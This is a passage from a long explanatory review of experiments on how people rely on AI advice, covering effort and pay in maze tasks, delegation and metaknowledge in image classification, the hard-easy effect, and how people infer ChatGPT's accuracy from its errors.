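The fourth experiment tested whether people check more when correct answers earn more. Each of 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 16 mazes, two at each bonus rate.

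The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate (interval 1.5 to 4.3). This implies that someone who would accept 67% of wrong exits at the one-cent rate would accept about 44% at the 50-cent rate.

This response makes sense under the benchmark. A person who accepts every exit gets six of the eight mazes right, so solving all eight would earn an extra 2 cents at the lower rate and an extra dollar at the higher one. At the study's basic pay of 20 cents a minute, that would cover less than a second of work per maze at the lower rate and about 38 seconds at the higher one. Following a highlighted path might well take less than 38 seconds, but searching a 50×50 maze could easily take more, so people who still accepted wrong exits when each correct maze paid 50 cents were not necessarily careless.

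By the same reasoning, the bonus should have had more effect on people who saw the path, but Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed both groups together, so their estimate does not show whether it did. They also measured only whether people accepted wrong answers. Better pay might have made people reject more right answers too, which would reduce the benefit. And because each person experienced both rates, the contrast may have made the bonus more noticeable than if they had experienced only one.

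Still, at least some participants were not following a fixed rule of deferring on hard mazes, because if they all had been, pay would not have affected their behavior.

Holstein and colleagues varied what they paid people for rather than how much they paid. They gave 180 people at most five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. At that rate, someone who values the effort of classifying an image at a penny should accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. If that person would be right 90% of the time, they should accept an answer that has a 75% chance of being right.

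The other two groups earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. One group could earn a 3-pence bonus on every image, and the other a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. All three groups could earn at most £1.80. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy, since it rewarded working alone even when the AI was likely to do better.

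In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could choose whether to ask for AI advice, and here too pay affected reliance: they asked less often when money depended on their answers. In one experiment, the money made people more accurate only when AI advice was available. This suggests that the money changed how they used the AI more than how hard they thought about the questions.

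### What people would pay for an explanation

The fifth experiment used cognitive effort discounting to measure how much people valued the AI's path. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggested exit for 100 credits and doing it with the path as well for 50. The next offer for the path option was lower if they chose it and higher if they didn't. After five choices, the offer should have been close to the amount at which the person found both options equally attractive. If it ended at 73 credits, for example, the path was worth 27 credits to that person.

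People gave up about 27 credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. In a separate comparison on medium mazes, people gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted path and 7 for a written one. Both differences were statistically clear, although each came from only 38 people. The gap between medium and easy mazes is larger in money, because 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on easy ones. The highlighted path was worth about 2.7 cents on a medium maze and half a cent on an easy one.

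Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret these amounts as the value of saved effort, but the amounts also include the value of being right, because participants earned credits for correct answers. Someone who accepts the AI's exit without a path can expect 80 credits out of 100. If the path let them answer every maze correctly, it would be worth 20 credits to them even if they did not mind effort. Accuracy could therefore account for most of the 27 credits on medium mazes. On easy mazes, where people were nearly always right, the 10 credits are more likely to reflect saved effort.

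The published formula for adjusting the offers also has a problem. If a person chooses the path twice in a row, the formula lowers the offer from 50 to 25 credits and then raises it to 37.5, when it should lower it again. This may be a misprint, but if the software used the same formula, it could not have recorded a value above about 67 credits and would have understated how much the path was worth to the people who wanted it most.

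### What a constant 80% leaves open

The maze experiments support the view that people weigh the work of checking against its benefits. They are less informative about whether people also judge the AI's accuracy, because the AI was right 80% of the time at every maze size. Its mistakes were spread evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so participants had no pattern in its errors to notice.

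In the first experiment, people who simply relied on whichever was more accurate, themselves or the AI, would have behaved much like people trying to save effort. They would have trusted themselves on easy mazes, where they were nearly always right, and the AI on hard ones. Accuracy alone could also explain the effect of pay, though less easily, since people who try harder for 50 cents also become more reliable and have less reason to defer to the AI.

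The results also fit a looser rule of thumb, "accept the answer unless something looks wrong". A person following this rule would reject a path that turns blue and accept an exit with no path, without considering how often the AI fails. The rule worked reasonably well on these mazes. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time on hard mazes, people following the rule would have accepted many more wrong exits, and the experiments cannot establish whether participants would have noticed and changed their behaviour. Testing this would require an AI that gets worse as the task gets harder.

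The effect of difficulty may also depend on the task. Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped both studies early. They attribute this to people skimming for key words, which meant that five paragraphs were not much more work than one. In the second study, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the long text and no explanation mentioned skimming, scanning or searching.

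That explanation is plausible, but it resembles the one for the medium mazes, where the researchers also concluded afterwards that the task had not been hard enough. Researchers could predict where overreliance should rise if they had an independent measure of effort, such as the time people need to solve or check each item. The researchers also mention that small interface changes, including a progress bar, a name for the AI and a statement of its accuracy, affected the results in their pilot studies.

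### When more effort does not settle the answer

In many hard decisions, unlike in a large maze, spending more time does not reveal the answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of difficulty with 200 people in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the suggestion.

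The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if their answers were spread evenly over all five. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Participants labelled some of these before they saw any AI suggestions, which gives the comparison that the maze experiments lack. The percentages below, calculated from the published coefficients, are how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer:

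| Biographies | Without AI | AI's answer shown | AI's answer and highlighted words shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

By the usual measure, overreliance without highlights rose from 21% on easy biographies to 74% on hard ones. But on hard biographies, about half the participants chose the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing its suggestion. Seeing the suggestion raised the share who chose that answer by 17 percentage points on easy biographies and 22 on medium and hard ones, so most of the rise in overreliance did not come from how people used the AI.

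Reliance probably still rose with difficulty. If the AI only ever moved people towards its answer, it persuaded about 18% of people who would otherwise have chosen a different answer on easy biographies, 29% on medium ones and 46% on hard ones. The increase is much smaller than the usual measure suggests, and the figure for hard items comes from only three biographies.

Some of the AI's errors are also debatable. One hard biography describes a woman with a doctorate in organizational behavior who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. Accepting the AI's suggestion of "professor" hardly shows poor judgement, but it counts as an error because the dataset lists her as a psychologist.

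Participants had little financial reason to resist the AI. They earned a penny for each right answer, and the AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies each person saw with its help. Even a perfect check would have been worth only about a quarter of a penny per biography, or a little over one second's work at the study's average pay.

The highlighted words seemed to help on easy biographies but not on hard ones, the reverse of the pattern in the mazes. The evidence is modest. The highlights' effect on agreement with the AI varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118), and the differences within each level of difficulty were not statistically significant.

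The two results are compatible because the explanations did different things. People can check the AI's exit from a maze by seeing whether its path crosses a wall. Highlighted words show only what influenced the AI, so readers still have to decide whether "research" in a biography points to a professor or a psychologist. On an easy biography, they already know the answer and may notice that the AI has reacted to the wrong word. The easy biographies also left more room for improvement than the easy mazes, because people accepted about a fifth of the AI's errors on the biographies and almost none on the mazes.

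A smaller laboratory study avoids the problem of people who start out wrong. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) had 34 people identify objects in noisy images, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They estimated each person's mental workload from electrical activity in the brain. The AI was right 80% of the time at each of three preset levels of difficulty, as in the mazes. People relied on it appropriately when their workload was low but tended to rely on it too much when their workload was high. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI made no significant difference.

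Participants in this study had a fixed six seconds for their first answer and had to give it before they saw the AI's, so accepting the AI's suggestion could save them little time. Doubt about their own answers explains their greater reliance on the AI for demanding images better than a wish to finish sooner does.

### Checking the answers of language models

A language model's explanation is usually text, so it is more like the written path than the highlighted one. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) applies the cost-benefit account to people who label text with a model's help. Reading and checking the model's explanations takes a lot of effort, and people who saw them agreed with its labels more. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

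Explanations can still help when people are able to evaluate them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations worked best for logic problems in words, while the best results for visual reasoning came with the model's stated probabilities.

Other experiments make errors easier to find, as the blue marking did in the mazes. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some people saw how uncertain a language model was about its answer as a whole. They reported searching the internet on 51% of the questions it got wrong and 40% of those it got right. People who saw no uncertainty, or saw it for each small piece of text, did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Showing uncertainty about the whole answer directed people's checking towards errors, but they still left about half of the wrong answers unchecked.

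Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried giving fact-checkers the evidence without the AI's opinion. When the AI assistant showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, fact-checkers relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and selected quotations, it helped them on claims the AI judged correctly and did not hurt them on claims it got wrong. The benefit disappeared as the fact-checkers gained practice, perhaps because they got better at finding the evidence themselves.

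People may also misjudge how much effort an AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could choose whether to use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist. They used it more often than a separate group's stated preferences had predicted, and people overestimated its benefits on such tasks. Weighing benefits against drawbacks leads to good decisions only if the estimates are roughly right, and people here seem to have relied on AI because they expected it to save more effort than it did.

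## Handing tasks over: whether people know when they are likely to be wrong

People need a sense of which items they are more likely to get wrong in order to weigh their own error rate against an AI's. Experiments can test whether people have this sense by asking them to decide, for each item, whether to let an AI answer.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) reported a series of such experiments in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, which *Information Systems Research* published in 2022. People on Mechanical Turk classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories each time. In the first experiment, 154 of them could press a button to hand a photograph to an AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy (77%) but never saw its answers. They earned 5 cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

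Another 149 people worked alone. A third group of 146 also classified every photograph themselves, and the researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had chosen which photographs to hand over. In this calculation, the AI kept the photographs where it estimated its chance of being right to be at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and handed over the rest.

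| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could hand photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the photographs | 89.9% |

The button for handing photographs to the AI raised people's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). They would have been more accurate if they had handed over every photograph. When the AI could pass photographs to people, it gained 10 points, even though those people were less accurate than it on average. Only three of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone.

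### Which photographs people handed over

When the photographs were fairly easy, people delegated sensibly, handing over more often as difficulty rose. According to regression lines fitted by Fügener and colleagues, the delegation rate rose from about 2% for photographs that everyone working alone got right to 18% for those that 70% got right. The rate stopped rising among harder photographs, at 19% for those that 60% got right and 17% for those that only 20% got right.

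Saving effort was not the main motive. On average, participants spent 58 minutes on the experiment and earned $4.45. Pressing the button 100 times would have earned them $4.35 in far less time.

In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They taught one group to delegate unless their certainty was 4. For another group, the software applied this rule automatically.

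| Group | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 34% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule delegated far more, which suggests they were not reluctant to use the AI. But even the group with the enforced rule only matched the AI working alone.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", meaning knowledge of what they know. Participants consistently handed over the photographs they felt unsure about, but how sure they felt was a poor guide to whether they were right on the hard ones. Average certainty, estimated from the fitted lines, was 3.9 for photographs everyone got right, 2.9 for those 60% got right and 2.8 for those only 20% got right.

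This comparison uses averages for each photograph, which can hide what individuals know. If half the participants are sure they recognise a bird and the other half know they are guessing, average certainty is middling even though everyone has judged their own chances well. In the free-choice group, the accuracy of the answers people kept rose with their certainty, from 43% at certainty 1 to 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4.

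The AI's weaknesses may partly explain the disappointing result. If the answers that people kept under the enforced rule were also right 87% of the time, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the photographs it received. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some people may have overstated their certainty to keep control, as Fügener and colleagues suspect. Still, the AI seems to have done much worse on photographs that people found hard than its overall accuracy of 77%. People who rated their certainty at 3 may therefore have been better off keeping the photograph, but the rule required them to hand it over.

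The AI had a similar disadvantage when it delegated. The 89.9% figure for the best possible division implies that people were right on about 56% of the photographs the AI got wrong and 76% of those it got right. The AI gained more from delegating than people did because its estimates better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. This supports a weaker version of Fügener and colleagues' explanation, in which people could predict their own errors to some extent, but less well than the AI could predict its own.

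### When feedback did not help

In a third experiment, half of the 289 participants received feedback after every photograph, showing their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. Both groups delegated 12% of photographs, and their accuracy was nearly the same, at 54% with feedback and 53% without.

These participants were much less accurate than the earlier ones, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to a general decline in the quality of work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. Handing over every photograph would have raised their accuracy by more than 20 points, but the median participant in each group handed over just one in 100. Misjudging *which* photographs are hard cannot explain such a low rate. Either these people greatly overestimated their own accuracy, preferred to answer for themselves, or paid little attention to the button.

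In a fourth experiment, Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of all the photographs, which lowered the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People working alone got 48% right, and those who could delegate to the AI handed over only 7.6% of photographs. They had less to gain from the AI than participants in the third experiment, so delegating less was reasonable. But the two experiments recruited people separately, so the difference in delegation may have another cause.

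### When people can see the AI's answer

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found that people used an AI well on a similar task. Participants sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and airplane. The researchers distorted each picture with one of eight levels of noise. People were nearly always right at the lowest level and little better than chance at the highest. Each person worked with an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. They weren't told which kind they had, but they saw the right answer after every picture.

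The AI showed its answer as a shaded grid of the categories. One dark square meant it was confident, and several pale squares meant it was not. Seventy-five people saw the grid only after giving a first answer, as in a judge-advisor experiment. Another 60 saw it alongside the picture, except in some blocks of pictures that they classified without help.

Without a first answer from the second group, Tejeda and colleagues had to infer reliance from a statistical model. The model uses the pictures that people classified without help to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, and from these a chance $\theta$ of being right unaided. If the AI's answer is right, the chance that the person's final answer is right is

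$$\theta + (1-\theta)\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of switching to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. For example, if people would be right half the time alone but are right 80% of the time when the AI is right, $\alpha$ must be 0.6.

The model let $\alpha$ vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which AI it was. People switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more often to the more accurate AIs. The researchers could observe switching directly in the 75 people who gave a first answer, and these people showed the same pattern.

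Tejeda and colleagues compared these choices with thousands of possible policies, each specifying a switching rate for every combination of the two confidence levels. The average participant's policy was more accurate than 97% of these policies with the weakest AI, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the strongest.

These percentages are ranks, so they do not mean that people achieved 97% of the possible benefit. The comparison policies were also random, and many made no sense (some switched more when the AI was unsure, for example), so beating most of them is a modest test. People switched some of the time in most situations, which must have lowered their accuracy somewhat, because the best policy always switched in some situations and never in others.

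Even the AI that was less accurate than people on average made them more accurate. This is a stronger sign of good judgement, because people could benefit from that AI only by following it selectively. With the other two AIs, people were about as accurate as the AI alone, which they could also have achieved by always copying it.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, reached similar conclusions from 132 people who saw the AI's answer alongside the picture. The participants' accuracy was close to that of someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI. When they reported low confidence, they were considerably more accurate than the AI was on the same pictures, so they were not just deferring to it whenever they felt unsure. But they rated their confidence with the AI's answer in view,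 so a low rating may partly reflect the AI's visible uncertainty.

### Why the two sets of experiments differ

Tejeda and colleagues give feedback as one explanation for their participants' success, but feedback made no difference in Fügener and colleagues' third experiment. A more promising explanation is what people could see when they decided. Tejeda and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while Fügener and colleagues' participants had to decide without seeing either, knowing only an average.

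Seeing the AI's confidence helps people decide when to hand a task over, because the same pictures tend to be hard for people and AI. In Tejeda and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's confidence and the AI's ranged from 0.28 for the weakest AI to 0.47 for the strongest. When people were unsure about one of the less noisy pictures, the strongest AI also had low confidence 72% of the time and high confidence only 14% of the time. People who can't see the AI's confidence will often hand over pictures on which it is also low, because they can't pick out the 14% on which it is high.

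The source of the difficulty may also matter. Heavy noise in an image is obvious, so people know they are likely to be wrong. But a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed can look easy to someone who mistakes it for another breed. That person may be wrong without feeling any doubt, and so have no reason to hand the task over.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists who study confidence have long reported a related pattern, the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Overconfidence is measured as average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, so someone who is 70% sure on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

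In *Overconfidence*, Pulford and Colman (1997) asked 150 students general-knowledge questions from Trivial Pursuit. Each student answered 20 questions of one difficulty level and said how likely each answer was to be right.

| Questions | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 21% | 29% | +8 |
| Medium | 58% | 48% | −10 |
| Easy | 79% | 68% | −11 |

Confidence fell by 39 points from easy to hard questions, while accuracy fell by 58. The students recognised that the hard questions were harder but underestimated how much harder. Telling half of them the right answer after each question made no significant difference overall.

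If people rely on AI according to their confidence, the hard-easy effect should make them rely on it too little when a task is hard. Suppose an AI answers 25% of the hard questions and 72% of the easy ones correctly. Students with average accuracy and confidence would keep the hard questions because they would expect a 29% chance of being right, although the AI would actually do slightly better than them. They would hand the easy questions to the AI, although they would answer those better themselves.

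The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If a person's typical error rises from 10 on easy items to 30 on hard ones, and an algorithm's stays at 10, the best weight on its advice rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A person who thinks their own error has only doubled will choose 0.8, so they rely more on the advice for hard items, as they should, but not enough.

The usual worry is the opposite, that people will rely too much on an AI that also fails on hard items. Overconfidence can partly offset the mistake of not noticing that the algorithm has become less accurate. If the algorithm's error also rises to 30, the best weight on its advice stays at 0.5. Someone who hasn't noticed the algorithm's decline would choose 0.9 if they judged their own error correctly, but 0.8 if they were overconfident.

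### Whether the effect is real

The hard-easy effect may be largely a product of how researchers measure confidence. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed studies of questions with two possible answers, where confidence runs from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). On this scale, someone who gets every question right cannot be overconfident, and someone who gets only half right cannot be underconfident. Random errors in reporting confidence therefore lower average confidence on very easy questions and raise it on very hard ones.

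Chance in the accuracy scores causes a similar problem. If four people would each get 75% of questions right in the long run, and all say they are 75% confident, two might score 80% on one test and two 70%. The first two would look underconfident and the others overconfident, though all four know their ability exactly. After Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems, the effect almost disappeared.

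In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) mathematically derived the conditions under which the effect occurs and found that all types of judges will show it in almost all realistic situations. Observing the effect therefore reveals little about how people think.

Pulford and Colman's result is less affected by chance variation in the accuracy scores, because they sorted the questions by how well an earlier group had answered them. Participants' mistakes in using the confidence scale could still account for some of it.

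The source of the noise matters for reliance. If people know their chances of being right but report them imprecisely, the hard-easy effect exists only in their reported confidence, and their decisions about advice may still be sound. If their private sense of their chances is noisy, they will rely on the AI too little on hard items even without any bias towards overconfidence. Fügener and colleagues' delegation rates help here because they measure behaviour. The rates stopped rising on the hard photographs, as we would expect if people's private judgement were noisy or overconfident.

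*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are also most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. People who see a model's stated confidence may therefore rely too much on the model for hard questions, even if they accurately judge their own chances of being right.

### Less confident people do rely more

The hard-easy effect is compatible with the finding, from the experiments on coins and crowds, that people give advice more weight when they are less confident. As a task gets harder, people become less confident and rely more on advice. But their confidence falls less than their accuracy does, so their reliance rises less than it should if the AI stays accurate.

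Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, measured how people's reliance on AI varies with their confidence in their own answers. They asked 216 people to use 12 facts about a patient to judge whether the patient had heart disease, or to use match statistics to judge whether the home team had won a football match. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then saw an AI's answer if it differed from theirs. They switched to the AI's answer in 45% of the 2,669 cases where the two differed. Each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of switching by 0.49 percentage points.

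Following their confidence did not make these people good at choosing when to switch, as the figures for the disagreements show:

| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 47% | 31% |
| AI right | 53% | 69% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 54% | 38% |
| Final answer right | 50% | 46% |

People did no better than if they had switched at random at the same rates, which would have made them right about 50% of the time on heart disease and 45% on football. Their confidence influenced what they did but apparently contained almost no information about who was right.

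They also relied on the AI less for football, even though they needed more help with it. Across all the football matches, their first answers were right 46% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, compared with 63% for heart disease. They had no feedback and did not know the AI's accuracy, so they may have relied on it less because they believed they understood football. The two tasks differ in many ways, so this is not a clean test of difficulty, but it shows that people can be worse at a task without feeling that they need more help.

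Two qualities of confidence, calibration and resolution, explain this result. Calibration is how well a person's overall confidence matches their accuracy, and resolution is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones (Koriat, 2012). Poor calibration leads people to delegate too many or too few items, while poor resolution leads them to delegate the wrong ones. Kornowicz and Thommes's participants had very poor resolution when they disagreed with the AI. Tejeda and colleagues' participants probably had good resolution, since they were naming everyday objects.

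### Confidence before and after using generative AI

In the first event-planning experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 people planned four events and asked for ChatGPT's plan 81% of the time. The odds that they asked were about a fifth as high when they were one standard deviation more confident in their own planning, and about five times as high when they were one standard deviation more confident in the AI.

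Confidence mattered much less once people had the advice. The researchers scored reliance from 0 to 1 by how similar a participant's plan was to the AI's. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence was associated with a drop of only 0.03 in this score, and the same increase in confidence in the AI with a rise of 0.02. Among people who asked for the advice, 53% of plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's.

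The researchers removed one important step from each of the AI's plans to see whether people would notice. Only 15% of the plans by people who asked for advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who didn't ask. Self-confidence did not predict who would include it. People who asked still made more complete plans overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

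In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from an AI or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. If people credit themselves with what the AI contributed, practice with an AI could make them worse at judging when they need it. Neither experiment varied difficulty, so they cannot show whether this happens more on hard tasks.

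### Comparing a tool with one's own speed

Even people who know how well they and a tool perform can choose badly. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) asked 508 people to colour in a grid of 225 squares by number as fast as possible. They could do it by hand or use a tool that imitated generative AI. The tool took up to 210 seconds and coloured up to 75% of the squares wrongly, and participants then had to find and fix the errors. They knew the waiting time and error rate in advance.

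Participants first completed one grid by hand and one with the tool. They then stated the longest wait they would accept at a given error rate, and the highest error rate they would accept at a given wait. The researchers calculated the best answers from each person's times. For example, one participant took 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to fix the errors of a tool that was wrong on 35% of squares. Using the tool was therefore faster whenever the wait was under 130 seconds, but this participant was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

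People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate or both slow and inaccurate. They used it too little when its speed and accuracy were middling, for example with an error rate of 5% to 15% and a wait of 25 to 100 seconds. Qiao and colleagues call this the "gulf of impatience". People used the tool too much when it was very good in one respect and very bad in the other, either almost instant but wrong on 50% to 75% of squares, or nearly perfect but taking two minutes or more. The researchers call this the "gulf of overreliance".

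Two thirds of participants said they had estimated how long each method would take, and 39% mentioned a gut feeling about what was tolerable. Neither group chose noticeably better than people who didn't mention that strategy. About a quarter mentioned fun or effort. Someone who enjoys colouring by hand and dislikes waiting may be slower without having chosen badly by their own standards.

The results also depended on which question people answered. When they chose the longest wait they would accept from a tool that made many errors, they seemed too willing to use a fast, inaccurate tool. But when they chose the highest error rate they would accept from a tool with little or no wait, they seemed too reluctant to use it at almost any error rate.

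The scale-end problem that Juslin and colleagues found in confidence ratings could produce this reversal. When a tool makes so many errors that the best maximum wait is close to zero, people who miss the best answer can only choose too long a wait, which looks like overreliance. When the wait is zero and the best maximum error rate is near the top of the scale, most misses are too low, which looks like impatience. People who adjusted their answers in the right direction, but not far enough, would show both patterns without being especially impatient or trusting.

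## Diagram and detection tasks: what people infer from errors on easy and hard items

To decide whose answer to use, people need some idea of the AI's error rate as well as their own. On hard items, they need to judge how much worse the AI gets, if at all. They rarely have figures for this, so they infer it from the answers they have seen and their assumptions about machines.

The tasks that are hard for an AI are often different from those that are hard for people, though people might assume they are the same. An early version of ChatGPT passed a business school exam, yet ChatGPT also miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models can summarise vast amounts of text and handle dozens of languages, but they have also failed at reworded riddles. Researchers call this uneven pattern the jagged frontier. An error on an easy item may reveal little about how a system with this pattern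 does on hard ones.

### Missed targets

In two experiments published in 2006, people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. They trusted it less and used it less when it made errors on easy trials than when it made errors only on difficult ones. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its mistakes on easy trials could be misses or false alarms.

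This reaction would make sense if the aid were a person. Suppose a strong maths student gets 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 60% and 10%. The weak student is eight times as likely to fail an easy problem (40% against 5%), but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 50%). If a teacher initially thinks a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, one easy failure should make the teacher 89% sure that the student is weak, while one hard failure should make the teacher only 64% sure. Similarly, success on a hard problem is better evidence of ability than success on an easy one.

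A machine's errors need not follow this pattern. An aid could miss some easy targets because of an odd software flaw and still find most of the hard ones. Someone who stopped using it on hard trials would then lose its help where they needed it most.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the logic of human ability to AI. In their model, a person's impression of how hard a task is for the AI is

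$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda \delta_H + (1-\lambda)\delta_A$$

where $\delta_H$ is how hard the task is for people and $\delta_A$ is how hard it really is for the AI. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 0 judges the AI by its own record, and someone with a $\lambda$ of 1 assumes that it struggles exactly where people do. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection.

The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults online who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. It is far weaker than current models, but it suits this test because it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

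The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 people also solved ten problems each, but estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had got each one right. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success of a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
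| Expected success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's expected lead | 5 points | 35 points |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were hard for humans. For every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's success by about 3 points and their estimate of a person's success by nearly 7.

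Participants expected ChatGPT's accuracy to fall only about half as fast as people's as problems got harder, so they also expected its lead over people to grow. Someone with these beliefs who wanted the right answer would have more reason to use ChatGPT on the hardest problems than on the easiest, even while expecting it to get a third of the hardest ones wrong. However, these beliefs compare ChatGPT with a random person, and people who overestimate themselves on hard problems would expect it to have a smaller lead over them.

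Participants expected ChatGPT to do slightly better than people on the easiest problems, but it did worse. On the hardest problems, it did better than they expected. People who acted on these beliefs would rely on ChatGPT too much on easy problems and perhaps too little on hard ones. Participants' estimates explained 39% of the variation in whether people got a problem right, but only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT did.

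It is less clear why participants expected ChatGPT's performance to decline more slowly with difficulty. They may have believed that difficulty affects machines differently, or just that machines are better at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation as at least part of the answer. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for people fell with difficulty about as gently as the estimates for ChatGPT did. But this tenth is more likely to include participants who give high ratings to every problem, and their ratings will barely fall with difficulty whatever they believe about ability.

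### What one answer changes

In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, which was either easy or hard for people, and gave a new estimate for the first one.

They updated much as the teacher in the example would. The regression results imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered their estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Neither inference was justified for ChatGPT, because how hard a problem was for humans did not predict how well ChatGPT did on it.

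Failures may have a smaller effect because failing an easy problem suggests low ability, but the easy problem is also less similar to the hard one that participants were predicting. If people learn partly from similar problems, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, these two influences would work against each other after a failure and together after a success.

People also judge other kinds of error by human standards. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The two types of answer differed in how easily a person could have misunderstood the question in the same way. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but a person could more easily have mistaken the question for one about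 installation.

Of the parents who saw the less understandable kind of error, 39% chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) then used the chatbot, so there is little evidence about actual use. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who gave up on it because of one strange mistake probably misjudged it.

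### Choosing after sixty decisions

With enough experience, people may learn where an AI fails. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems, labelled blue and green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random person or the AI, and saw whether the one they chose had solved it. At the end, they chose who would answer ten more problems of each colour.

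Using people for the blue problems and the AI for the green ones would produce an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone.

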